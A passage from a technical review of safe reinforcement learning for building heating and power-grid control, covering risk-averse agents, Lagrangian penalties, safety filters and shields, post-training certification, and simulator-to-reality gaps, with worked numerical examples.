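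An ordinary learning algorithm predicts only the average future cost, which is not enough to estimate CVaR. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), an extension of SAC, predicts the whole distribution of costs. The version McCarthy and colleagues ran represents this distribution with 32 values in order of size, so fewer than two of them describe the worst 5%.

McCarthy and colleagues also replaced WCSAC's original way of calculating CVaR, because it failed in two robot navigation tasks. With a budget of 10 for the worst half of episodes, the original reached 14.3 and 25.8. The replacement uses an equivalent formula that is easier to optimise:

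CVaR_α(X) = min over β of { β + E[ max(X − β, 0) ] / α }

For the 100 months above, β = 600 gives 600 + (0.05 × 400)/0.05 = 1,000, as before. With this formula, the agents reached 9.0 and 13.0, meeting the budget in one task and narrowly missing it in the other.

A cautious agent can also fail to find a good solution. In the maze with an occasional guard on the short path, WCSAC found the safe long path in only 60% of training runs when the guard was present 15% of the time, and in 30% when the guard was present 10% of the time. In the other runs, it typically got stuck and took neither path.

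McCarthy and colleagues designed optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC) to explore more. It trains several networks to predict costs and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the agent has little experience of a situation. While exploring, it uses a high estimate of the reward and a low estimate of the cost, and shifts each action towards what those estimates suggest is best. The shift shrinks to zero by the end of training. ORAC found the long path in 100% and 80% of the runs.

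### Ten runs through simulated power cuts

McCarthy and colleagues then compared three methods in CityLearn. SAC with a Lagrangian method (SAC-Lagrangian) applied the budget to the average month, while WCSAC and ORAC applied it to the worst 5% of months. The budget for a 720-hour month was 720, or one degree per hour. The researchers trained each method ten times, with a different random seed each time.

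| | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −605.9 | −1,417.6 | −1,299.3 |
| Average monthly cost | 772.6 | 623.3 | 629.6 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of months | 861.2 | 699.7 | 702.8 |
| Energy needs unmet during power cuts | 61% | 66% | 63% |
| Power-cut hours outside the comfort band | 73% | 70% | 65% |

The values in the last two rows, 0.61 to 0.73, appear under a percent sign in the original table, but the text defines both measures as proportions, so 0.65 most likely means 65%. A reading of 0.65% seems very unlikely, because the building would then be outside the comfort band for less than half an hour of the roughly 72 hours without power each month, and would meet more than 99% of its energy needs from solar panels and a battery.

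SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its own average budget by 7%, possibly because training discounted future violations by 1% per hour. This gave the most weight to the next few days, while the budget covered a month.

WCSAC and ORAC met the budget for the worst months, and their average temperature cost was just under a fifth lower than SAC-Lagrangian's. But their reward, which is negative because it penalises demand on the grid, was more than twice as far below zero.

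The CVaR agents, WCSAC and ORAC, also did little to reduce costs in the bad months specifically. Their average cost in the worst 5% of months was 12% higher than in the average month, compared with 11% for SAC-Lagrangian. They lowered costs in good and bad months alike, and SAC-Lagrangian might have done the same with a tighter budget, but McCarthy and colleagues did not test that.

The averages over ten training runs also hide differences between runs, which matter because an owner would install a single trained agent. The worst-month cost varied by ±38.7 for WCSAC and ±25.9 for ORAC. If these figures are standard deviations and the results follow a bell curve, about 30% of WCSAC runs and 25% of ORAC runs would exceed the budget.

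### A budget that hides the power cuts

Good hours can offset terrible ones in a monthly budget, as in the earlier example of a ten-hour power cut, even when power cuts are as common as in this test. Suppose the building is 5 degrees off target during all 72 hours without power and 0.4 degrees off for the other 648. The total is 72 × 5 + 648 × 0.4 = 619, almost the same as WCSAC's average. If every month is like this, CVaR is also 619.

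The power was out about 10% of the time in this test. Under the illustrative statistics used earlier for CityLearn's outage model (1.5 two-hour cuts a year), it would be out 0.03% of the time.

At the lower rate, an agent could ignore power cuts completely and still pass, because they would use little of the monthly budget. The cuts would last 15 minutes in an average month and, at 5 degrees off target, add about 1.2 to the cost. Even if the worst 5% of months were exactly those with the longest cuts, the cuts in those months would last about 3.7 hours on average and add 18 to the CVaR, or 2.5% of the budget.

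A separate budget for the hours without power would expose the failure. With the same allowance of one degree per hour, that budget would be 72 degree-hours in the test, and the example above would use 360.

### Overloaded lines on a transmission grid

Pan and colleagues tested the Lagrangian method on their transmission task, which uses a grid of 118 substations. They compared PPO trained with this method (PPO-Lagrangian) to ordinary PPO, which ignored the safety costs, and to two simple rules. "Merit order" switches on the cheapest generators first until they cover demand plus a 5% reserve, without considering the lines. "All on" keeps every generator running.

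The percentages in the table are shares of the day's half-hour steps. In one stress test the researchers reduced every line's limit by 15%, and in the other they raised demand by 15%.

| Controller | Daily cost (£ million) | Reserve too low | Overload | Overload, lower line limits | Overload, higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.58 | 7.3% | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Merit order | 2.89 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
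| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.50 | 0% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| All on | 4.34 | 0% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The safety charge cut overloads from about 17 half-hours a day to nearly three. It also more than doubled the daily cost, although PPO's cost was low partly because it ran the grid outside the limits.

PPO-Lagrangian falls between the two simple rules, merit order and running all generators, in both cost and overloads. An operator could also get an in-between result by using one rule on some days and the other on the rest. A mix with the same cost as PPO-Lagrangian would have overloads in about 8.6% of steps, compared with 5.9% for the agent. The agent also beats such a mix in both stress tests, so it learned something useful about which generators to run. The comparison doesn't include a conventional optimiser that plans around the line limits, which would be a harder test.

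The remaining overloads were also small. The total overload per day, summed over half-hour steps, fell from 248 MW with PPO to 1.8 MW with PPO-Lagrangian. The average per overloaded step fell from about 15 MW to about 0.6 MW. Since the cost function is proportional to the size of the overload, the agent has little reason to remove an overload of half a megawatt. A cost function that counted overloaded lines, like the one in RL2Grid, would give the agent more reason to remove these small overloads but would not reflect their size.

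Even so, PPO-Lagrangian did not meet the hard limit, because its average cost stayed above zero. A budget of zero is in theory a hard limit, since costs can't be negative and so average zero only if no violation ever occurs.

The agent did meet the reserve requirement in all three tests, probably because it controls reserve directly. Switching on another generator adds spare capacity wherever that generator is. But the load on a line depends on where all the power enters and leaves the grid, so more generation in the wrong place can increase it.

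### Two tasks where the method made things worse

In two other tasks from Pan and colleagues, agents trained with the Lagrangian method had more violations than agents trained without it. One is the distribution task with six large customers, in which the agent earns more reward for lower energy losses. Without control, losses were 2.89 MWh a day and about 0.21 connection points per step were outside the voltage band. PPO, which never used the safety cost, reduced these figures to 1.94 MWh and 0.0003. PPO-Lagrangian reduced them to 2.41 MWh and 0.017, which is about fifty times as many violations as PPO.

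Pan and colleagues explain that violations became rare early in training, so the Lagrangian method had little to learn from and settled on a cautious policy. The results also suggest that reducing losses and controlling voltage are mostly compatible goals, although the paper describes them as conflicting. Lower consumption reduces both the losses in the wires and the drop in voltage, so an agent trained only to reduce losses also corrects the voltage.

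In the second task, which uses the twelve small devices, the Lagrangian agents broke the limit in 7.94 steps a day during the stress test with a narrower voltage band. That was much more often than agents with a fixed penalty and only slightly less often than idle devices. A simple rule that adjusts each device according to its local voltage also did better than the Lagrangian agents, at 5.97 steps a day.

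The Lagrangian agents in RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR also did worse than the unconstrained agents. The transmission task is therefore the exception among these grid experiments, and the method's success there doesn't show that it will work on another grid.

### Harms that carry no charge

PPO succeeded on the distribution grid, but it cancelled about 17 MWh of the customers' electricity use each day and postponed another 11 MWh, all to save less than 1 MWh of losses. The results table doesn't show this, and neither the reward nor the safety cost included the cancelled consumption. The policy could therefore be rated safe even if it forced a factory to stop work.

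SafeOR-Gym shows that much depends on what counts as a safety cost. Ramanujam and colleagues include three energy tasks among its nine environments: scheduling generators, planning new power stations and lines over several years, and operating batteries on a transmission grid. Environments in the suite have up to 4,280 observations and 272 actions. In tests of several safe learning algorithms, some tasks were manageable and others were beyond current methods.

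In the scheduling task, the safety cost covers overloaded lines, generators that change output too fast and generators that switch on or off too soon. Unmet demand and missing reserve only reduce the reward, so an agent could leave customers without power and still incur no safety cost. In the planning task, unmet demand does count as a safety cost. A statement that an algorithm "met its safety budget" therefore means little without a list of what the safety cost covers.

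The scheduling task also corrects many impossible requests before applying them, and penalizes the agent for making them. A researcher could similarly penalize the agent for the excess requests that version 3 of CityLearn records.

### Many buildings, one limit

When many buildings share a limit, each agent needs to know how much of it to use. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues propose a method that treats λ as a price that the buildings agree on. They tested it with electricity prices, demand and solar data from CityLearn.

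Each agent trains alone with many different values of λ and receives the current value as one of its observations, so it learns how to behave at any price. In operation, every building keeps its own copy of the price. If N buildings share a limit c, each one updates its copy according to

λ_i ← max{ 0, λ_i + α (g_i − c/N) }

where g_i is the building's current use of grid power and α is a step size. It then moves its copy towards the average of its neighbours' copies.

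The exchange with neighbours is essential because when buildings average their prices, one building's excess offsets the other's unused share. Suppose two buildings share a limit of 10 kW, and one needs 8 kW while the other needs 2 kW, so together they meet the limit exactly. Without the exchange, the first building is always 3 kW above its equal share of 5 kW, so its price keeps rising and it cuts back unnecessarily. With α = 0.01, the price would reach 15, the highest value used in training, after 500 steps.

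The experiment confirmed this. Some buildings needed twice as much electricity as the rest, and the limit was the same 27% of peak demand. The district met the limit with and without the exchange, but without it the high-demand buildings reached the maximum price and kept postponing consumption. With the exchange, the backlog of postponed consumption stabilised. At a limit of 20%, even the full method failed, and the backlog kept growing. Measuring only grid power would not have revealed either failure.

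The method came within 0.2% of the cost of a central controller and ran with up to 1,000 buildings. It scales partly because it assumes that one building's actions don't affect another's conditions. This assumption is reasonable for batteries in separate houses but not for voltages and line flows, which every building on a network influences.

The limit is also weak because it applies to average consumption over time. A district could draw its full peak for a quarter of the day and almost nothing for the rest, and still average 27%. A limit on the average might be enough for a contract covering a month's energy, but it wouldn't protect a transformer that overheats within an hour.

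### Which kinds of limit the methods meet

Penalizing violations worked best for limits on totals and averages, such as degree-hours over a month or average grid use. Small violations add up, so the agent gets frequent feedback, and it can make up for a bad hour in later ones. Penalties also worked for the reserve requirement. It applies at every step, but an agent can meet it simply by running more generators.

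None of the methods reliably met limits on individual lines or voltages at every step, and the CityLearn agents did poorly during power outages. These violations are either too rare to give the agent much feedback or too small a part of the total to affect the penalty. More training or a better-chosen penalty may reduce them further.

A penalty for violations also has no direct effect after training. The agent has learned to avoid penalized actions, but nothing in the method checks each action before the equipment carries it out. Enforcing a hard limit requires either such a check or a proof that the policy can never violate the limit.

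## Can a filter on the agent's actions guarantee the limits?

A safety filter checks each requested action against a model of the building or grid and changes any that would break a limit. It can do this from the first step of training, when a Lagrangian method has no violations to learn from yet.

The model is an extra requirement, since an ordinary learning agent doesn't need one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 studies of learning agents with hard safety guarantees. Six of them dealt with power systems, and all six used simulators.

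### Three ways to correct an action

Projection replaces an unsafe request with the closest safe action. The filter solves an optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − a‖² over u, subject to g_i(s, u) ≤ 0 for every limit i

Here a is the requested action, u is the applied action and s is the current state. Each g_i is positive if the model predicts that u would break limit i. The filter applies the safe action closest to the request, so it leaves a safe request unchanged. The backup controller in the first version of CityLearn worked this way, changing each request to the nearest action that met the building's needs.

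Shielding simulates the requested action and, if it breaks a limit in the simulation, replaces it with any action that passes the same test. This suits choices such as which power line to switch, where it makes little sense to look for the safe action "closest" to the one requested. If the list of actions is short, the filter can instead use masking, which tests every action beforehand and lets the agent choose only from those that pass.

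A fallback filter hands control to a conventional controller, such as a thermostat, whenever the agent's requested action fails the check. This takes little computing because the filter needs only one safe action per step, but that action doesn't take into account what the agent was trying to do.

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms. None of the filtered agents broke a limit. On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the most reward on average. Projection intervened more often, partly because it moves the system to the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions remain for the next step. Small rounding errors could also leave the optimisation without a solution, so projection needed its own fallback. Both systems were small and had known equations,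 so the ranking may not hold for buildings or grids.

### A cold room and a wrong model

Suppose a room is at 19°C, must stay above 18°C, and it is −5°C outside. The filter predicts the temperature an hour later, T', with the model

T' = T + 0.1(T_out − T) + 0.5u

where u is the heating power in kilowatts. The agent requests 1 kW. The model predicts 19 − 2.4 + 0.5 = 17.1°C, which is too cold. To reach 18°C, the heating must satisfy 16.6 + 0.5u ≥ 18, so the filter raises the request to 2.8 kW.

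The filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If the room loses heat faster than the model assumes, with a true coefficient of 0.15 instead of 0.1, the temperature falls to 19 − 3.6 + 1.4 = 16.8°C, even though the filter solved its problem correctly.

An engineer who knows that the coefficient lies between 0.10 and 0.15 can require the limit to hold for every value in that range. The cautious filter then applies 5.2 kW.

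| Heating power | Temperature if the coefficient is 0.10 | Temperature if it is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kW, as requested | 17.1°C | 15.9°C |
| 2.8 kW, from the filter | 18.0°C | 16.8°C |
| 5.2 kW, from the cautious filter | 19.2°C | 18.0°C |

Being this cautious uses an extra 2.4 kW in a house that doesn't need it, and it protects the room only if the assumed range includes the true coefficient. An open window could push the coefficient above 0.15.

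### Two filters for buildings

*Optimal Management of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler check that doesn't predict the next step. Its agent controls a house's cooling, solar panels and battery every 15 minutes. A thermal model tracks the temperatures of the indoor air, the outer walls, the attic air and the contents of the house. The model gives the indoor temperature at which the house would eventually settle for each level of cooling. The filter allows only levels that lead to a temperature between 18 and 22°C. It changes any other request to the nearest allowed level and penalises the agent in proportion to the correction.

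In Huo and colleagues' simulation of a summer day, the indoor temperature stayed between 18 and 22°C, although many of the agent's requests were far outside the allowed range. But the filter and the simulated house used the same equations with the same parameters, so the test couldn't show the effect of a wrong model. Huo and colleagues attribute the precise control to the exact parameters.

A model error could do more harm with this rule than with a prediction from the measured temperature. In the heated room, the model's settling temperature is −5 + 5u, so the rule requires at least 4.6 kW. If the true coefficient is 0.15 and the agent always chooses the minimum, the room drifts down towards 10°C. The hourly filter would also let the room fall below the limit, but because it starts from a new measurement each time, the room would settle at about 16.9°C if the heater were large enough.

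*CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024), a Python tool for simulating smart grids, can build a filter that allows for a range of possible errors. It stores the equations for every battery, heat pump and line in symbolic form and builds the filter from them automatically. The user can choose projection or replacement, add a penalty for corrections, and enter an uncertain parameter as a range, such as a charging efficiency between 0.90 and 0.99. If a battery has room for 1.9 kWh, charging it at 2 kW for an hour might add 1.98 kWh, so a filter that allows for the whole range would cut the power to about 1.92 kW.

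Eichelbeck and colleagues showed the value of allowing for forecast errors, though they tested model predictive controllers rather than filtered agents. The controllers ran a heat pump and a battery for 48 hours and had to keep a house between 20 and 22°C. They used the previous day's outdoor temperature as their forecast, which was too warm for a long period. A controller that made no allowance for forecast errors failed after about 30 hours. Three versions that did stayed within the limits, and their costs differed by only about 1%.

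The filters use the same cautious constraints, so the result is encouraging for them too. But if a forecasting method supplies no error range, CommonPower calculates one from the difference between the forecast and the true value. A controller in a real house can't know that difference in advance. The paper tested learning agents with perfect forecasts, and it reported costs but not how often the filter intervened.

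### When no safe action exists

In the room example, the filter's correction to 2.8 kW leaves the room at exactly 18°C. If it is still −5°C outside, the room needs 4.6 kW in the next hour to stay at that temperature. The heater can supply only 4 kW, so the room falls to 17.7°C even at full power.

A filter that looked further ahead would have used the full 4 kW immediately. The room would then be at 18.6°C after one hour and 18.2°C after two, and would fall below 18°C only in the third. If the cold spell lasts two hours, that is enough to keep the room above 18°C. Predictive filters therefore approve an action only if they can find later actions that lead to a state from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Krasowski and colleagues explain that if the search fails at a later step, the filter can carry out the rest of its last successful plan.

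If the cold continues, even the best plan fails, because a 4 kW heater can hold this room at only 15°C. The designer must decide what the filter does when it can't meet the limit. One solution is to penalize violations heavily instead of forbidding them, so that the filter picks the least harmful action. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) did this for a drone. In simulation, about 0.2% of training steps broke a limit, but the trained agents broke none when tested with the filter.

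On a power grid, a single fault can leave an agent with no safe action. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield in Grid2Op on an agent that could either do nothing or disconnect one line. Before each action, the shield simulated one step. According to the appendix, the shield replaced the action with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its load limit. The main text instead describes a shield that searches for the nearest safe action and uses a threshold of 100%.

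Malik also tested a hierarchical agent, in which a learned policy chooses general switching actions and a lower layer checks and carries them out. The table shows results averaged over 20 episodes on the 14-substation grid, each with a forced line outage.

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak line loading | Shield interventions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 50 | 121% | 0 |
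| Ordinary agent with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical agent with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield helped the ordinary agent survive three times as long but did not keep the lines within their limits. A likely reason is that doing nothing isn't safe after an outage. In the earlier three-line example, losing line A overloads line B, and disconnecting either B or C would overload the last remaining line even more. The city needs more local generation, which isn't among the actions the agent can take.

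A one-step check can also approve a series of actions that ends badly. In tests with no forced outages, a controller that Malik calls "random safe", which apparently picks actions at random and filters them through the shield, survived an average of only 102 steps.

The hierarchical agent did much better, but the shield intervened only once in every four episodes, so most of the improvement probably came from the agent's own choices. Testing this agent without the shield would settle the question, but the stress test doesn't include that comparison. On a larger grid with 59 power lines, all the controllers survived for 200 steps. Peak loading was 88% for the ordinary agent without a shield and 87% for the hierarchical agent with one, which gives little support to Malik's conclusion that ordinary agents are insufficient for grid control.

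The test was also short, at 200 five-minute steps, or less than 17 hours. The paper still contains a note to its author to insert the missing figures, which is another reason to treat the numbers with caution until someone repeats the experiment.

### Missing measurements

A filter with a perfect model can still fail if its measurement of the current state is wrong. Suppose the thermometer in the example reads 19°C but the room is at 18.5°C. The filter applies 2.8 kW and the room falls to about 17.6°C. To allow for an error of up to half a degree, the filter would have to apply 3.7 kW.

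A filter can guarantee the limits only if someone knows the largest possible error. CityLearn uses −9999 to mark a missing reading, and a filter that treated that value as a room temperature would turn the heating up to full power.

When sensors reveal only part of the state, the filter can track every state that fits the observations so far and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to six small puzzles, such as guiding a rover that has only noisy information about its position and battery. The filter required information about which changes of state were possible, but not how likely they were. Agents with the filter had no violations in 5,000 training episodes, compared with an average of 3,153 violations for agents without it.

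A building is harder to treat this way. Its temperatures vary continuously, and how quickly the air cools depends partly on heat stored in the walls, which a room thermometer doesn't measure. When the filter has less information about the building, it has to allow for more possible states and can approve fewer actions.

### One limit for many agents

If each building has its own filter, every filter can work correctly while the buildings together overload a shared transformer. In the earlier example, 17 buildings drew 170 kW through a 150 kW transformer.

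A central filter could project all the requests at once onto the closest set of actions that meets the limit. This would cut each building's power by about 1.2 kW, whether the building is heating a bedroom or charging a car that nobody needs soon. The filter would also need every building's request before any building could act.

Fixed shares avoid the need for communication. Each of the 17 buildings may draw up to 150/17, or about 8.8 kW, so the total cannot exceed the transformer's 150 kW limit. But if one building wants 12 kW while the other 16 draw 5 kW each, its filter cuts the request to 8.8 kW even though the total would be only 92 kW.

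Eichelbeck and colleagues let groups of buildings choose their actions first, without considering the grid. The grid operator then balances the result with its own equipment, such as a gas turbine. This lets each group act independently, but the operator must have enough equipment in the right place. CommonPower also saves computing time by checking the power flow only for the forecast conditions, so a forecast error could still overload a line even when a solution exists.

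### Why count the interventions?

A filter can produce a perfect safety record even when the agent hasn't learned to keep a room warm. Suppose two heated rooms never fall below 18°C all winter. The agent in the first room has learned to request enough heat, but the agent in the second requests 1 kW every hour and the filter keeps raising the request to 4.6 kW.

The second room is also more vulnerable to model error, because the filter always leaves it at the limit. If the true heat loss coefficient is 0.15, this room will be about 16.9°C for much of the winter. An agent that aims for 20°C and adjusts to the measured temperature rarely needs the filter, so an error in the filter's model affects it much less.

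Researchers should report how often a filter intervenes, how large its corrections are and how often it finds no safe action. In a real building, more frequent interventions could also be an early sign that a sensor has drifted or that the occupants' habits have changed. Infrequent interventions are reassuring only if violations are also rare, because a filter with a wrong model may let dangerous actions through.

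Studies differ in how they report the filter's interventions. Krasowski and colleagues give the share of steps with an intervention and find that lower shares often go with higher rewards. Huo and colleagues plot the requested and applied cooling but don't give an intervention rate.

### Agents that depend on the filter

An agent trained behind a filter never experiences the results of the unsafe actions it requests, so it may not learn to avoid them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. They trained agents behind a filter, with different penalties for the filter's corrections, then tested the agents with and without the filter.

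| Weight of the penalty | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the agents could barely fly the route without the filter. A larger penalty restored the score, but every agent still broke limits once the filter was removed.

Adding a filter only after training can lower an agent's performance. A drone-flying agent trained without a filter or a penalty for violations scored 222.1 on its own but 200.2 with a filter. It kept choosing actions that the filter corrected, which made the drone's movements jerky. Similar behaviour in a building could wear out a heat pump.

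The evidence on removing a filter is mixed. In the puzzles from Carr and colleagues, agents had 502 violations after learning if their shield was removed suddenly, 5 if it was removed gradually, and 1,023 if they never had one. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that in a snake game, an agent trained without a shield did better than agents trained with one when all of them played without it, including some that had received a penalty of 100 for each blocked action.

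One reply is to keep the filter permanently. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that this need not reduce the performance an agent can eventually reach. They assume a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it could lead to a state from which no controller can guarantee safety. Such a filter removes only actions that no safe policy could use, so the best filtered policy performs as well as the best safe policy.

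Perfect filters are hard to build. Oh and colleagues tested two approximations on a simulated car in Safety-Gymnasium. A filter that simulated the car's future path prevented every violation, while one that relied on a learned estimate of safety let some through. The simulation-based filter had a major advantage because stopping makes a car safe. No equivalent action exists for a house in winter or a grid with an overloaded line.

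An agent should therefore depend on a filter only if the filter is always available. If the filter's software crashes or a sensor fails, a conventional controller should take over, because an agent that has always had a filter may be especially unsafe without one.

### Certifying the agent after training

Another approach is to prove that a trained agent will stay within the limits, so it needs no filter in operation. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated heating and cooling system in Morocco. The agent sets the thermostats in eight zones every ten minutes and has to keep each zone between 20 and 26°C.

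The proof uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much an output can change when an input changes. If a constant is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. Ziadi and colleagues recorded many simulated steps and measured the largest gap, ε, between neighbouring records. A new situation that is within ε of a recorded one must lead to a similar temperature. The greatest possible difference is the buffer

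r = L_z ε_z + L_o ε_o + L_u L_π ε_x + L_w ε_w

The four terms cover differences in zone temperatures, other observations such as weather and occupancy, the agent's response, and outside disturbances. L_π is the constant for the agent's neural network, and the other constants describe the building. The terms add up to 0.372 + 0.277 + 0.332 + 0.016 = 0.997°C.

The certificate requires the buffer to be smaller than 3°C, which is half the width of the comfort band. It also requires every recorded step to end with the temperature at least one buffer inside the band, between about 21.0 and 25.0°C. The published margin of 2.003°C is the difference between 3°C and the 0.997°C buffer, not the distance the rooms stay from the limits.

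To support the second condition, the paper states that all temperatures stayed between 20 and 26°C for the year. The condition requires more than this, so the statement isn't enough to confirm the certificate.

The margin also depends on the estimated constants. Ziadi and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the neural network's sensitivity from its weights, but for the building they used the largest sensitivities in the simulator's data. The true values could be higher, and if they were twice as high, the buffer would be about 2°C and every recorded temperature would have to lie between 22 and 24°C. The data come from a typical weather year with fixed occupancy schedules, so an extreme heatwave or a house full of guests could fall outside the certified conditions.

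Ziadi and colleagues certified a different agent from the one that produced their main comfort result. The earlier agent left at least one zone outside the comfort band in 15.4% of steps, compared with 46.6% for rule-based control, and used 2.4% less energy. They trained the certified agent with 99% of the reward weight on comfort, because agents trained with more weight on energy operated closer to the limits and were harder to certify. They don't report how much energy the certified agent used.

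## Why might a controller that is safe in simulation fail in a real building?

Filters, certificates and agents trained in a simulator all depend on a model of the building. The transfer gap is the difference between a controller's behaviour in the simulator and on real equipment. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a set of tests for traffic-signal controllers, divides this gap into four parts that also apply to a house. A thermometer in direct sun may give the agent wrong measurements. A stuck valve may prevent the equipment from carrying out the requested action. The walls may lose more heat than the simulated ones, which changes the effect of each action. The occupants may be uncomfortable in damp air, even though the agent's reward was based only on temperature.

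Few studies have directly measured the gap between simulation and real buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of controllers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, cites a survey in which only 11% of reinforcement learning studies had applied the method in a real building. Much of the evidence therefore comes from recorded data or from tests in which a second simulator stands in for the real building.

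### Why a small error can break a limit

Training a policy to use little energy pushes it towards the limits it must stay within. In winter, each degree above the minimum temperature takes more electricity, so the policy that uses the least keeps the simulated room barely above the minimum.

Suppose the simulated room stays m degrees above the limit, and the real temperature differs from the simulated one by an error e. The real room breaks the limit whenever e is below −m. If the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, this happens with probability

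p = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An average error of 0.63 degrees in either direction, which is a good result for a building simulator, corresponds to a σ of about 0.79. The table also shows what happens if the real room is half a degree colder than the simulated one on average.

| Margin above the limit in the simulator | Time below the limit, no average bias | Time below the limit, real room 0.5 °C colder on average |
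|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 50% | 74% |
| 0.5 °C | 26% | 50% |
| 1 °C | 10% | 26% |
| 2 °C | 0.6% | 3% |

With the same model error, an efficient controller that aims to keep a building half a degree above the minimum temperature lets it fall below the minimum a quarter of the time, while a wasteful one that aims for two degrees above almost never does.

The table overstates the danger for a building that responds quickly, because a controller that reads a thermometer every few minutes can correct an error before it grows. The table is more realistic for slow systems such as underfloor heating. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) points out that underfloor heating responds late and often overheats rooms because the floor stores so much heat.

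Training can also make the simulator's errors matter more, because it keeps the policy with the highest simulated score even if part of that score comes from a mistake in the simulator. For example, if the simulated walls hold heat too well, a policy that switches the heating off early looks better than it is. The simulator's average error on past data may not reveal this mistake, because the old controller may never have switched the heating off early.

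### Google's calibrated simulator

Goldfeder and Sipple (2023), in *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control*, measured how far a simulator drifts from a real building. They modelled a two-storey, 68,000-square-foot office in Mountain View, California, with 127 heating and cooling devices. The simulator divides each floor into a grid of small cells and calculates the heat flow between them. One technician set it up from the floor plans in under three hours.

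Goldfeder and Sipple calibrated the simulator by trying 100 combinations of eight physical properties, such as wall density, and keeping the one that best reproduced the recorded temperatures. For each test, they started the simulator from the building's measured state, replayed six hours of recorded control settings and compared the final simulated temperatures with the recorded ones.

| Test period (July 2023) | Average error after six hours |
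|---|---|
| Thursday, 1:40 to 7:40 am, used for calibration | 0.64 °C |
| Friday, 1:40 to 7:40 am | 0.63 °C |
| Friday, 11:40 am to 5:40 pm | 1.18 °C |

Calibration helped, since the error without it was 2.1 °C. But the error nearly doubled during the day, when most of it was in the same direction, with a median of 0.98 °C. The simulator didn't include radiation, so it left out heat from the sun, and calibration on a summer night couldn't make up for that. Manjavacas and colleagues also name solar heat as a main difference between their simulated house and the real one.

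The fitted properties are another reason for caution. Six of the eight ended at the edge of the permitted range, which suggests that the best fit lay outside it. The simulated interior walls have less than half the density of air and conduct heat about twice as well as copper, although Goldfeder and Sipple call the fitted densities and conductivities plausible for building materials. They do acknowledge that an unusually high rate of heat exchange with the outside air probably compensates for the missing radiation.

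A model that makes accurate predictions for the wrong reasons can fail when conditions change. It can also be accurate on average but wrong about particular rooms. After six hours, the simulated temperatures were too low in rooms near the outer walls and too high in those in the middle. An agent trained on this model could learn to underheat the middle of the building.

The six-hour test also replayed the existing controller's decisions, so it measured the simulator's error only under familiar operation. Goldfeder and Sipple warn that agents are prone to learning false patterns from a simulator. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024), a follow-up by the Google researchers, still included no results from an agent trained on the simulator and then run in the buildings.

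### The idealised heat pump in CityLearn

CityLearn's developers, Nweye and colleagues, explain that its second version uses a simplified heat pump model, which follows an ideal refrigeration cycle and has an efficiency that depends only on temperature. If the simulated heat pump delivers 3 units of heat per unit of electricity and the real one delivers 2.5, then 2 kWh of electricity produces 5 kWh of heat instead of 6. A room that stores 2 kWh per degree would end the hour up to half a degree colder than planned.

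In *Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings*, Nweye and Nagy (2024) report that a simulated house in Austin used about 30% less electricity in June than the city's average customer, and they blame the heat-pump model. This gap is weak evidence of a fault in the model, since a second house with the same kind of heat pump used 13% more than average, and electricity use varies a lot from house to house.

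Nweye and colleagues sensibly recommend CityLearn for quick comparisons between controllers, and more detailed simulators for absolute amounts of energy and money. A comparison can still be correct if an error affects every controller equally. But the same error may invalidate a simulated record of staying above 18 °C, because a temperature limit is an absolute value. They also write that CityLearn still needs validation in real districts.

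### Missing measurements and lost commands

Some measurements that a simulator readily provides are difficult or expensive to get in a real house. Nweye and colleagues give the strength of sunlight as an example, because few services provide it in real time and most of those charge for it. A building's heat use at any moment is harder to measure than its electricity use. A controller may not know when an electric car will leave unless the driver enters the time.

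An agent trained with a sunlight reading may have learned to turn down the heating before the sun warms a room. If the owner replaces the reading with a rough forecast, the agent will sometimes turn down the heating on a cloudy day. Retraining without the reading avoids this problem but produces a different agent, whose safety needs testing again.

A real building may also not carry out commands as the simulator did. When the agent runs on a distant server, a slow connection delays its commands, and a lost connection stops them. A room that cools by 2 degrees an hour without heating loses half a degree if the command to heat it arrives 15 minutes late. The equipment may also be cruder than the simulated version. In the underfloor system of Manjavacas and colleagues, the agent can request any valve opening between 0 and 1, but the real valves are either fully open or fully closed.

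CityLearn's third version can inject lost commands and missing readings on purpose, but the user has to decide which faults to include.

### Changed occupants, equipment and weather

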